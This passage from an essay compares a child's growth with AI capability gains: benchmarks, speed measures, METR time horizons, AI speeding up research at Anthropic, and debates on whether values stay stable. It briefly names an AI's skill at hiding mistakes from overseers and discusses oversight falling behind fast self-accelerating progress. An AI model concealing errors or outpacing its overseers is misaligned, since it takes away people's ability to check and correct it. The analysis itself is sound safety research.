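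He also can't settle how to compare the gaps. On one measure of brain size relative to body size, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger if we divide the scores (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger if we subtract them (a difference of 5 against 2). Without an interval scale, or a meaningful zero, neither answer is better.

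I think the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different distances. Yudkowsky compares designs, Grace asks how much work it takes to get from one level to another, and the game records measure performance. A child and the adult she becomes have the same design, so growing up covers almost no distance on Yudkowsky's measure, even though her performance improves by more than most adults differ from one another.

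In Grace's terms, a child is a rocket car being built from finished plans. Billions of children have grown to adulthood under those plans, so if part of the plans keeps values steady, that part has been tested for a very long time. Developers also fix a design before training each AI model, but they have no proven design for making a model better than any person.

### Whether intelligence has a single order

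Yudkowsky's line and Alexander's animal IQ make sense only if every mind has a place on one scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no such scale exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. Ranking two systems would require sorting all tasks into types, weighting each type, and combining the scores. Nobody has a principled way to choose the weights, so equally plausible formulas might give the same system very different scores.

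One objection is that a single broad score predicts a lot about a person, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that this correlation, to the extent it exists, holds within one species. Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests without having the range of abilities we would expect of a person with the same score.

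Their argument still allows some rankings. An adult is better than a five-year-old at nearly every mental task, so any reasonable choice of weights puts the adult ahead. An AI that beat the best experts at everything would likewise rank above people on any weighting. In both cases, the size of the difference would still depend on the weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will develop in that way. They expect it to remain a "strange intelligence" that is superhuman in some areas, subhuman in others, and makes unexpected mistakes even where it is brilliant. They agree with the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become humanlike before superhuman may be surprised.

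For the developmental analogy, the order in which abilities develop may matter as much as how much they grow overall. A six-year-old can't empty a stranger's bank account, and by the time she can, she has usually understood for years what it is like to lose something. If learned concepts help keep a child's values steady, it helps that she tends to learn them before she gains dangerous skills. A strange intelligence might acquire these concepts and skills in a different order. Language models might even have the advantage here, since they learn about loss and cruelty from human text before anyone trains them to use a computer.

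### The same tests for children and AI models

Several research groups have given children and AI models the same tasks. *KiVA* (2024), whose authors include Alison Gopnik, uses visual analogies based on experiments with children. Participants see an object change in colour, size, orientation or number, and must then apply the same change to another object. The models available in 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4V and o1, could not solve these problems as well as people can.

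In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from the kinds of puzzles found in textbooks for children under 12. It has 388 questions, such as following a tangled line to its end, finding the odd one out among similar shapes, or counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all of them and got 94.1 percent right. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7 percent.

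Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the leading models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only four questions out of 20, so the age comparisons are rough at best.

The scores have since risen. *ResVision* (2026), from November, introduces a different way of resizing pictures for a model and letting it inspect details in context. The method raised the average score of four models on all 388 questions from about 44 to about 72 percent. This table shows the percentage of correct answers by type of task:

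| Type of task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, January | Four models, pictures given directly | Same four models, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar shapes apart | 92 | 46 | 42 | 78 |
| Following lines and paths | 95 | 43 | 40 | 51 |
| Understanding space | 95 | 54 | 40 | 68 |
| Recognizing patterns | 98 | 54 | 64 | 90 |

The new method brought the models near the adult level at recognizing patterns but left them far below it at following lines. The comparison uses the same four models with and without the method, so some of the earlier failures must have come from the way the models received the pictures. This makes it risky to read a model's score as an age, because the score can rise when the model receives the pictures differently, even if its underlying ability hasn't grown.

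*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best check on whether children and models share a scale. It compares 22 AI models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks cover mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, working out what characters in a story believe and feel, completing visual patterns, and recognizing rotated shapes. The children's answers were scored with the Rasch model or a close relative, so every question has a known difficulty for children.

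Larger models did better overall, and the strongest were good at mathematics and language. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question correctly in one analysis. But every model scored close to chance on mental rotation, and even the strongest had trouble with visual patterns. The same model could therefore be at the top of the children's range on one task and below it on another, so averaging the two scores would misrepresent its ability on both.

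There is some evidence that models improve along a path similar to children's. On mathematics, sentences and stories, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, who were often younger, while larger models gave answers more like those of more able children. But within each task, the questions that were hard for children were only slightly more likely to be hard for models. Children were better at addition than at fractions, while models did comparatively well on fractions. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while models did better with solid ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that questions may work differently for models and people, especially those that involve reasoning.

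The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. One small model got between 48 and 84 percent of the vocabulary questions right, depending on the instructions. For a child, such a change in the odds of success would correspond to about 16 points on the scale on which the average child gains 13 points between ages ten and fifteen. Tan and colleagues used the same simple instructions for all models in the main comparison, which makes it fair between models but doesn't show how well each model could have done with other instructions.

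### From school ages to index points

The best-known use of childhood as a yardstick for AI is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wrote that models went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. The comparison gives non-specialists a quick sense of how much the models improved. GPT-2 could write a few plausible sentences before becoming incoherent, while GPT-4 could write useful programs and pass difficult school exams.

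But the comparison hides how uneven the models were. GPT-2 had read far more than any preschooler but couldn't do much of what preschoolers do all day, such as finding a toy or taking turns. *LEVANTE-bench* and *BabyVision* show that later models were still uneven, matching an able pupil in mathematics but doing worse than a small child on some visual tasks. School ages also aren't an interval scale, so "another jump of the same size" has no definite meaning. And like mental age, the scale stops at adulthood, so we couldn't assign an age to a superhuman AI.

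The comparison may also carry over an assumption about values. Calling a model a high-schooler suggests someone with the character that usually comes from years of being loved, scolded and forgiven, but Aschenbrenner's examples concern only what the models could do.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number that isn't based on age. Like the Rasch model, it estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. GPT-4 has about 126 points, and in September 2026 Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, 167.

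On some benchmarks, the best models answer nearly every question correctly. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The problems come from so many branches of mathematics that few, if any, mathematicians could be expected to solve nearly all of them.

OpenAI also reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. On 96 percent of the levels, the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, obtained the 99.9 percent using software features OpenAI designed to help the model manage its working information. With the foundation's standard software, the same model scored 62.7 percent. As with the picture puzzles, the score depends partly on the tools the model is given.

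The index rose by about 41 points from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, and a child gains about 45 points in broad ability between age five and the peak. These numbers are similar only by coincidence, so they don't show that AI has recently gone through something like one childhood. Epoch set the index's scale by assigning scores to two reference models. If it had assigned them 300 and 500 points, the same progress would have come to about 410.

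To convert between two scales, we need to have measured some of the same things on both. We can convert Celsius into Fahrenheit because we know the temperatures of melting ice and boiling water on each scale. We have no such shared measurements for children and frontier models. A five-year-old would fail every problem in FrontierMath, and Epoch's index doesn't include the tests that psychologists used to measure children's growth. In principle, researchers could give those tests to two models with different index scores and calculate how many points on one scale correspond to a point on the other.

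This would work poorly for a model that gets every question right, because the model could be slightly or enormously better than the test requires. It would also require each question to be equally hard for children and models of the same overall ability. Suppose instead that a ten-year-old gets 90 percent of addition questions right and 25 percent of fraction questions, while a model gets 75 percent of both. On addition, the child's odds of success are 9 to 1 and the model's are 3 to 1. Since tripling the odds counts as 10 points on the children's scale, she is 10 points ahead. On fractions, her odds are 1 to 3 and the model's are 3 to 1, which is nine times better, so the model is 20 points ahead. Which of them appears more able, and by how much, therefore depends on which questions the testers chose.

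Chess is an exception, because children, grandmasters and programs can all play one another. Chess ratings work much like the Rasch model, with an opponent in place of a test question, and a difference of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1. We can therefore compare a child's improvement with a program's fairly directly. But once programs beat every human nearly every time, games against people no longer show how much better one program is than another, so programs' ratings have to come mostly from games against other programs. Science, persuasion and running a company have no equivalent contest that a child, an expert and a superhuman AI could all enter.

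Nobody can say whether becoming superhuman would be twice a child's gain or half of it. But we can still ask about particular abilities, and some, such as skill at hiding mistakes from overseers, matter more than others for whether values last.

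## How fast each gain happens

Speed is a gain divided by what it took to produce it. We can't measure a child's gain and an AI's on one scale, so we can't strictly say which is faster, but we can compare what each gain takes. For a child, we can count the roughly twenty years it takes to reach adult ability, and the words heard, computation used and corrections received in that time. We can count the same things for an AI model, and which looks faster depends on what we count.

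Most of the AI figures below are for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The best models of 2026 are far more capable, but Meta published details of how it trained this one, which few leading developers still do.

### Five ways of counting

Meta reported using 30.84 million processor-hours to train the model on about 16,000 processors, which works out to about 1,930 hours, or 80 days. A 20-year childhood lasts 7,300 days, about 90 times as long. The 80 days exclude months of preparation, but even a full year would be 20 times as fast as a childhood.

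The answer is the opposite when measured by experience. Recordings of American families suggest that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year. At 5 million a year, a child hears 100 million words by the age of twenty. Meta trained Llama on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. That is about 11.7 trillion words, or 117,000 times the child's total. A child who reads a lot might double or triple the 100 million, which would hardly change the comparison.

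The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects to counting only words, because children learn most of what they know about the world by looking at it. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. If each carries one byte a second for 16 waking hours a day, a child takes in about 8.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes in 20 years (2 million × 57,600 seconds × 7,300 days). Llama's text, at four bytes a token, is about 6.2 × 10¹³ bytes, so on this count the child takes in about 13 times as much data as the model. But much of what a child sees is repetitive. Words are probably the better measure for values, although children also learn a lot about right and wrong from people's faces.

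Training an AI model probably takes more computation than a childhood. In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations (simple sums on two numbers) a second would be enough to match the brain, and many of his estimates fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁵ a second, a childhood of twenty years, or about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, takes 6.3 × 10²³ operations. Ajeya Cotra, in a forecast from the same year, used the same speed for about 32 years and got 10²⁴. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama, about 60 times the childhood figure. At the top of Carlsmith's range, a childhood would take 6.3 × 10²⁵, slightly more than Llama, but more recent models have used much more computation than Llama. None of these totals includes evolution, which shaped the child's brain in advance. Cotra put evolution's total at roughly 10⁴¹ operations, and including it would reverse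 the comparison.

The psychologist Martin Hoffman estimated that parents press children aged two to ten to change their behavior about 50 times a day, or more than 15,000 times a year. At 15,000 a year, that is 120,000 corrections over eight years. Meta did not publish a comparable total for Llama 3.1, but for the earlier Llama 2 it collected about 1.4 million human judgments of which of two answers was better, about 12 times the child's total.

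The last measure is how much a learner changes in the time its overseers take to respond. Between ages five and ten, a child gains about 25 points on the scale where 10 points triple the odds of success on a given item. That is about 0.42 points a month, which multiplies the odds by 3^0.042, or about 1.05. If parents need a month to notice a change and adjust the rules at home, the child's odds of success rise by about 5 percent in that time.

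For AI, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents, which are models that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, succeed at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. The odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of about 2.85 in seven months, or 1.16 a month. It is harder to say how long overseers need. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That work took 11 weeks, or about two and a half months. During a review of that length, odds growing at the rate in OpenAI's estimates would rise by about 45 percent (1.16^2.5 ≈ 1.45).

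| What we count | Child | AI model | Faster on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 20 years | 80 days | AI, about 90 times |
| Experience (words) | 100 million | 11.7 trillion | Child, about 117,000 times |
| Computation (operations) | 6 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁵ | Child, probably, about 60 times |
| Occasions for correction | 120,000 | 1.4 million | Child, about 12 times |
| Rise in odds of success while overseers adapt | 5 percent in one month | 45 percent in 11 weeks | AI |

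"Faster" here means the learner needed less of what we are counting, except in the last row, where it means the learner changed more. The last row is also the least certain, because the child's test items and OpenAI's research tasks have nothing in common and the month for parents is a guess. If parents also needed 11 weeks, the child's odds would rise by about 12 percent, still much less than 45 percent.

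### Which measure matters for values

If values last because of what the learner has absorbed, such as an understanding of cruelty and a dislike of it, then calendar time matters very little. If Meta had trained Llama on twice as many processors, the run would have taken about 40 days instead of 80 and produced nearly the same weights, and the model would have learned just as much about cruelty. The content of the training text would matter, and perhaps its order. The model processed far more descriptions of grief and remorse than any person could read, but it might still have learned only that people object to cruelty, without coming to object to it itself.

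If values instead last because other people keep correcting them, the relevant measure is correction per unit of capability gained. Between the ages of five and ten, a child receives about 75,000 corrections on Hoffman's figures and gains 25 points, or about 3,000 corrections per point. We can't calculate a comparable number for AI, because its capability isn't measured in such points, but we can see how the ratio changes for one developer over time. If its staff can make only a fixed number of careful judgments a year and its models start improving twice as fast, correction per unit of gain falls by half.

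A developer can also put more people on safety work. OpenAI reports that the working time it documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026. If a developer doubled its pace while increasing its safety effort by that much, effort per unit of gain would fall to 1.77 ÷ 2, or 0.89 of what it was before, which is a fairly small loss. But hiring doesn't help with checks that require waiting to see how a model behaves over several months.

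The table's count of corrections also makes AI look better than it should. The people who judged Llama 2's answers mostly saw one short exchange at a time, whereas a parent knows what the child did yesterday and what she promised afterwards. The timing of correction matters even more. A child is corrected while she is growing, but a model trained in the usual way finishes pretraining before anyone starts correcting its conduct. The largest part of the model's gain happens during pretraining, when correction per unit of gain is close to zero. Minai's complaint about civilizing an adult raised by wolves is partly about this ratio.

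Developers can produce as many corrections as they like by having one AI model judge another, but each correction is only as good as the judge. This is roughly like having each child raised by the next-oldest sibling. Either arrangement could work well if the first child or model turned out well and could still tell when the later ones were lying.

If adults behave decently mainly because their power is limited, the comparison should focus on how fast overseers adapt. The courts, police and banks that limit an adult's power existed before that adult was born. People would have to build many of the equivalents for AI while the models are improving.

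### The pace in late 2026

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon, the most widely used measure of how fast AI is improving, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing.

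To find a model's time horizon, the researchers fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a task takes a person, then find the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and a model usually finishes the ones it can do several times faster than a person.

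METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days. An online essay, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates about tenfold growth a year. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation and can no longer grow so quickly.

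Lawmakers can fall far behind at these rates. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. In that time, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(40/7), or about 52, if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, if it doubles every four months.

The best models' time horizons are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with its 2026 set of tasks. The doubling time seems more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the normal differences between people would change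 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent.

An error that doubles every horizon doesn't affect the growth from one model to the next, but an error that increases with task difficulty would. For example, if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

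A more serious objection is that the tasks aren't much like real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and mistakes rarely have consequences. He also thinks the people who did the tasks were too few and too similar to represent human ability. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which makes the fields natural targets for reinforcement learning, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that leading models had a time horizon of only about three minutes when they couldn't write out their reasoning first, and that this horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019.

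Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data on real research tasks inside AI companies. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts extrapolated from METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so OpenAI's agents still complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. But agents fail often enough on shorter tasks that people still have to check even quite short pieces of work.

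METR has since tried to measure harder and less tidy work. Its November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that needed judgment. The models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

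That unevenness matters for correction because overseers who want AI models to help check the values of other models need help with this kind of judgment. If models improve faster at coding than at judging, they become harder to oversee before they become very useful as overseers.

### Whether small steps keep values safe

Parents keep getting to know a child as she grows, and one commenter in a 2026 forum debate suggested that AI developers can do the same. If you can please a baby and keep working with it as it grows up, you can probably please the adult too. The commenter added that the analogy fails if the baby grows up overnight, because nobody has time to adapt. But developers also have help from improving models, which parents in that situation would not have.

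The commenter was replying to a writer who thinks we can learn nothing about a mature AI from the quirks researchers study in today's models, just as we can't learn what a modern computer program will do from the electrical details of a transistor. If that is right, going slowly doesn't help, because what researchers check early on will later disappear. Other readers weren't convinced. One pointed out that a very strong chess program with a preference for never losing its queen would still show that preference in its play.

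Suppose, as an invented example, that a large gain in capability has a 20 percent chance of damaging a model's values, and that dividing it into ten steps reduces the chance to 2 percent per step. If nobody checks the model, the total risk over ten steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, which is barely lower than with one large jump. Now suppose that overseers check after every step. They catch half of the damage after the large jump, because the new model is so unfamiliar, but nine-tenths of it after a small step. The large jump then leaves a risk of 10 percent, whereas the ten small steps leave 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2 percent. The benefit therefore comes from checking between steps, which requires overseers to have enough time.

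In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a new way of training could lead to AI capable of open-ended autonomous learning, which he thought models at the time could not do to any significant degree. He would bet that this change takes longer than a single training run, but his "cynical expectation" is that the transition, perhaps a couple of years long, "will be squandered".

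One reader argued that progress is gradual, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computation needed for pretraining rises as the 20th power of accuracy. A model that is 10 percent more accurate would then need 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as much computation. On this view, each generation can be only slightly better than the last, and developers can fix the problems they find before the next one. Byrnes answered that autonomous learning doesn't come from adding computation, so we can't use the smooth progress so far to predict how the shift to autonomous learning will go. The reader agreed that the shift could be frightening, and had already said that the argument about computation could fail if AI improved itself without people involved.

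The disagreement about speed turned out to be much smaller than it first seemed. Two years is a tenth of a childhood, but it is long enough for about nine reviews the length of METR's 11-week review at Anthropic. If Byrnes is right about the length of the transition, there is time to watch AI become superhuman, and the danger is that nobody will pay enough attention. Parents can be inattentive too, but a child usually has other adults around her who notice, while a developer under commercial pressure may have a reason to move on before anyone has looked closely.

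### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI progress would be much harder to keep up with if AI itself were speeding it up. METR went to Anthropic to find out whether it was. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models on a version of Epoch's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

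Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR put AI's share at about 80 percent, with a lot of uncertainty, and that the true speedup could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On the simplest reading, a doubled pace means one extra year of progress per year, and AI contributes 0.8 of that extra year. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". Employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR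 treated this as very weak evidence because the answers came from informal polls and because a company speeds up less than its employees feel they do.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that when METR included models from all developers, the increase in the pace of improvement was only 1.4 times. Different analyses of Anthropic's own data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but that including the unreleased models makes this implausible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI.

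Even a real doubling of pace wouldn't show that the process sustains itself. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months, and AI help cuts the next to six. If every later generation also takes six months, ten generations take 12 + 9 × 6, or 66 months. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on), any number of generations fits within 24 months. The evidence from Anthropic covers about one doubling, which fits both patterns. It also fits a third, in which research gets harder and the speed-up fades.

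In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that under the second pattern, in which the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. She also wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report "is missing too much". METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

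So far, nobody has shown a self-sustaining acceleration. At Anthropic, people still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant. At OpenAI, agents working by themselves succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and OpenAI says people remain central to the work. A self-sustaining acceleration without people would also require agents to choose what to research, and METR found models weakest at that kind of judgment.

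However, overseers may have trouble keeping up long before that. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each faster round leaves less time to check a new model before it helps build the next one. Childhood has no equivalent, since a gifted eldest child doesn't make her younger brother grow up any sooner. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, two of them around the time METR's researchers were there. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July had been low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, almost four months before the review came out.

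## Whether the learner changes in the same way

The changes that make a learner more capable can also alter its values. These changes happen in a child's brain and in an AI model's weights. The more alike the two processes are, the more likely it is that whatever keeps a child's values steady would also work in an AI.

### What changes in a growing child

Ahmad and Yap (2026) report in *Multiscale brain development across the human lifespan* that the brain reaches about 64 percent of its adult volume within three months of birth. Over the first year, grey matter, which contains most of the nerve cells' bodies, grows by about 97 percent, and white matter, the long-distance wiring, by about 93 percent. The main sensory regions reach their largest size in toddlerhood, but the association regions, which combine information from many sources and support abilities such as planning, reach theirs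 much later.

A child also becomes more capable while losing connections. *Development of prefrontal cortex* (Kolk and Rakic, 2021) describes this process in the region behind the forehead, which is important for planning and emotional control. Its nerve cells form before birth and then make synapses, the junctions through which cells signal to each other, until synapse density peaks at nearly twice the adult level at about three and a half years. The density then falls steeply in childhood and more slowly into the twenties, and experience helps determine which synapses survive. A language model usually keeps the same number of weights throughout training, and only their values change. This difference probably matters little for what the learner ends up wanting, because training can also push a weight so close to zero that it has almost no effect.

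Genes set much of the timetable for brain development. Monkeys born prematurely receive light through their eyes earlier than usual, but according to *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain*, their visual cortex still makes synapses at the normal rate. The synapses do seem to mature faster. *A genomic lifespan program that reorganises the young adult brain* describes a "genetic lifespan calendar" in people and mice. Gene activity in the brain changes in such a regular sequence that the researchers could estimate an individual's age from a tissue sample. Genes explain only part of how children's brains differ, however. Van Drunen, Dobbelaar and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic and environmental influences on structural brain development from childhood to adolescence*, studied twins between 7 and 14 and found that genes explained 18 to 59 percent of the differences in brain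 structure, depending on the region.

Puberty changes what a child wants. Baker, Galván and Fuligni (2024), in *The connecting brain in context*, explain that sex hormones act on the brain's reward circuits, and that adolescents become more sensitive to other people's reactions, keener to explore and readier to take risks. *Wanting to matter and learning to care* describes an auction experiment with girls aged 10 to 13, in which those further into puberty were more likely to overbid in ways that put reputation ahead of money. But the evidence about reward is mixed. Baker and colleagues also cite studies in which adolescents gave too much weight to bad outcomes, and others in which they seemed quicker to act rather than more attracted to rewards.

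Puberty is a harder test of whether values are stable than slow growth is. It changes what feels rewarding at an age when memory and mental speed are already close to adult levels, yet most people keep their early values. Some teenagers do start using drugs or taking other risks. On one hypothesis that Baker and colleagues discuss, new social norms and further brain maturation later reduce this behaviour, which would explain why many people with substance use disorders recover before adulthood without formal treatment. If so, values last through puberty partly because brain maturation and other people help restore them after they are disturbed.

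A child remains the same person as she grows up. *Topological turning points across the human lifespan* finds that the development of the brain's wiring changes direction at about ages 9 and 32, but neither change replaces the person. A girl who hated seeing a dog kicked when she was six still has most of the same nerve cells at sixteen, and perhaps the memory too. Throughout those years, her inborn drives have also made pain and disapproval unpleasant and company enjoyable. As she acquires each new ability, these drives continue to reward and punish what she does with it.

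### What changes in an AI

An AI can become more capable during a training run, by learning after release, or when a developer replaces it with a new model. Not all of these changes involve one continuous learner.

A training run usually starts with random weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights according to reward. One learner therefore changes continuously, as in childhood, but what drives the changes does not stay the same. A teenager may start to care more about her friends' opinions, but she still feels hunger, pain and affection. When a developer moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning, however, the new reward mostly replaces text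 prediction as the basis for adjusting the weights.

A new model that starts from random weights lacks a growing child's continuity, so its values have to form again. Sometimes a developer instead makes the successor by training the old weights further, which continues the same training run.

Learning after release would also resemble childhood because the model would act and learn at the same time. In an online discussion, Byrnes asked another researcher to imagine having a week to think of a good new AI experiment. The researcher could read AI papers and textbooks in random order, looking at every word for exactly one second, or could follow promising leads, reread confusing passages and stop to think. Byrnes thought it obvious that people would learn far more the second way. Pretraining is much like the one-second reading, whereas a curious child spends a lot of her time following leads.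 But a released model already has an educated adult's knowledge of many subjects, so its later learning has no equivalent of early childhood.

A single training run is still the closest match to childhood, and replacing one model with another is the furthest from it.

### Pope's three levels

Pope made the likeness between growing up and training more precise by dividing learning systems into three levels:

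| Level | What it does | In a person | In an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets how the system learns | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the system has learned | Connections between nerve cells | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies stored knowledge to the current situation | Momentary activity of nerve cells | Momentary activity in the network |

Suppose a girl burns her hand on a stove. Her genome gave her nerves that detect heat and a brain that learns from pain. The burn changes some connections in her brain. The next time she sees a stove, those connections produce activity that makes her keep her hand away. In an AI, the training code determines how feedback changes the weights, and the weights then determine what activity each new input produces.

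Natural selection acts on the top level by changing genomes. Genes don't carry what parents have learned, so their children have to learn it again. Training an AI and growing up both change the middle level. Pope concludes that training corresponds to one person's lifetime of learning rather than to evolution.

Pope uses this to explain why people like ice cream, which was Yudkowsky's example of evolution producing a desire it never selected for. In this account, the genome supplies circuits that reward sweet and fatty food. When someone eats ice cream, the circuits respond, and the person wants it again. The lesson for developers would be not to reward an AI for bad actions. Pope doesn't claim that this is easy, because developers often use trained reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

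Pope also thinks that brains and language models learn in similar ways, mostly by prediction with a smaller amount of reinforcement. Most of the researchers who arrived at this combination were not trying to copy the brain. He takes that as a sign that few methods of building powerful minds work well, and that the minds they produce will be less varied than Yudkowsky fears.

Byrnes is much more pessimistic than Pope, but in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he too likens the genome to the code and a lifetime of learning to training. He points out elsewhere that learning and thinking are less separate in a brain. Someone who thinks about a hard scientific question for ten minutes ends up with different connections in their brain, and the changes from the first five minutes help with the next five. Similarly, a child who broods over an insult can come to hate someone without any new experience.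 Language models don't normally change their weights while they answer, so they start each conversation in the same state.

A human genome builds a reward system that helps make people kind. Even if the genome corresponds to an AI's training code, the developer's code may not contain anything similar.

### The reward system that nobody can write down

Byrnes pressed this objection in 2023 in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply to an essay by Pope and Nora Belrose. He asks whether most children become decent adults because parents and society shape them with rewards, punishments and other experiences, or because inborn drives make them want to fit in, imitate people they admire and be kind. He leans towards the drives. Talk of shaping children into kind adults sounds to him almost as absurd as shaping them into adults with four-chambered hearts. He accepts that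 parents can do great damage, for example by isolating a child from all human contact.

Byrnes guesses that the human drives behind compassion would fill hundreds of lines of pseudocode (a plain-language outline of a program), and says nobody knows what those lines are. Pope and Belrose found it encouraging that human drives are fairly simple, but Byrnes doesn't see how a simple solution helps people who don't know what it is.

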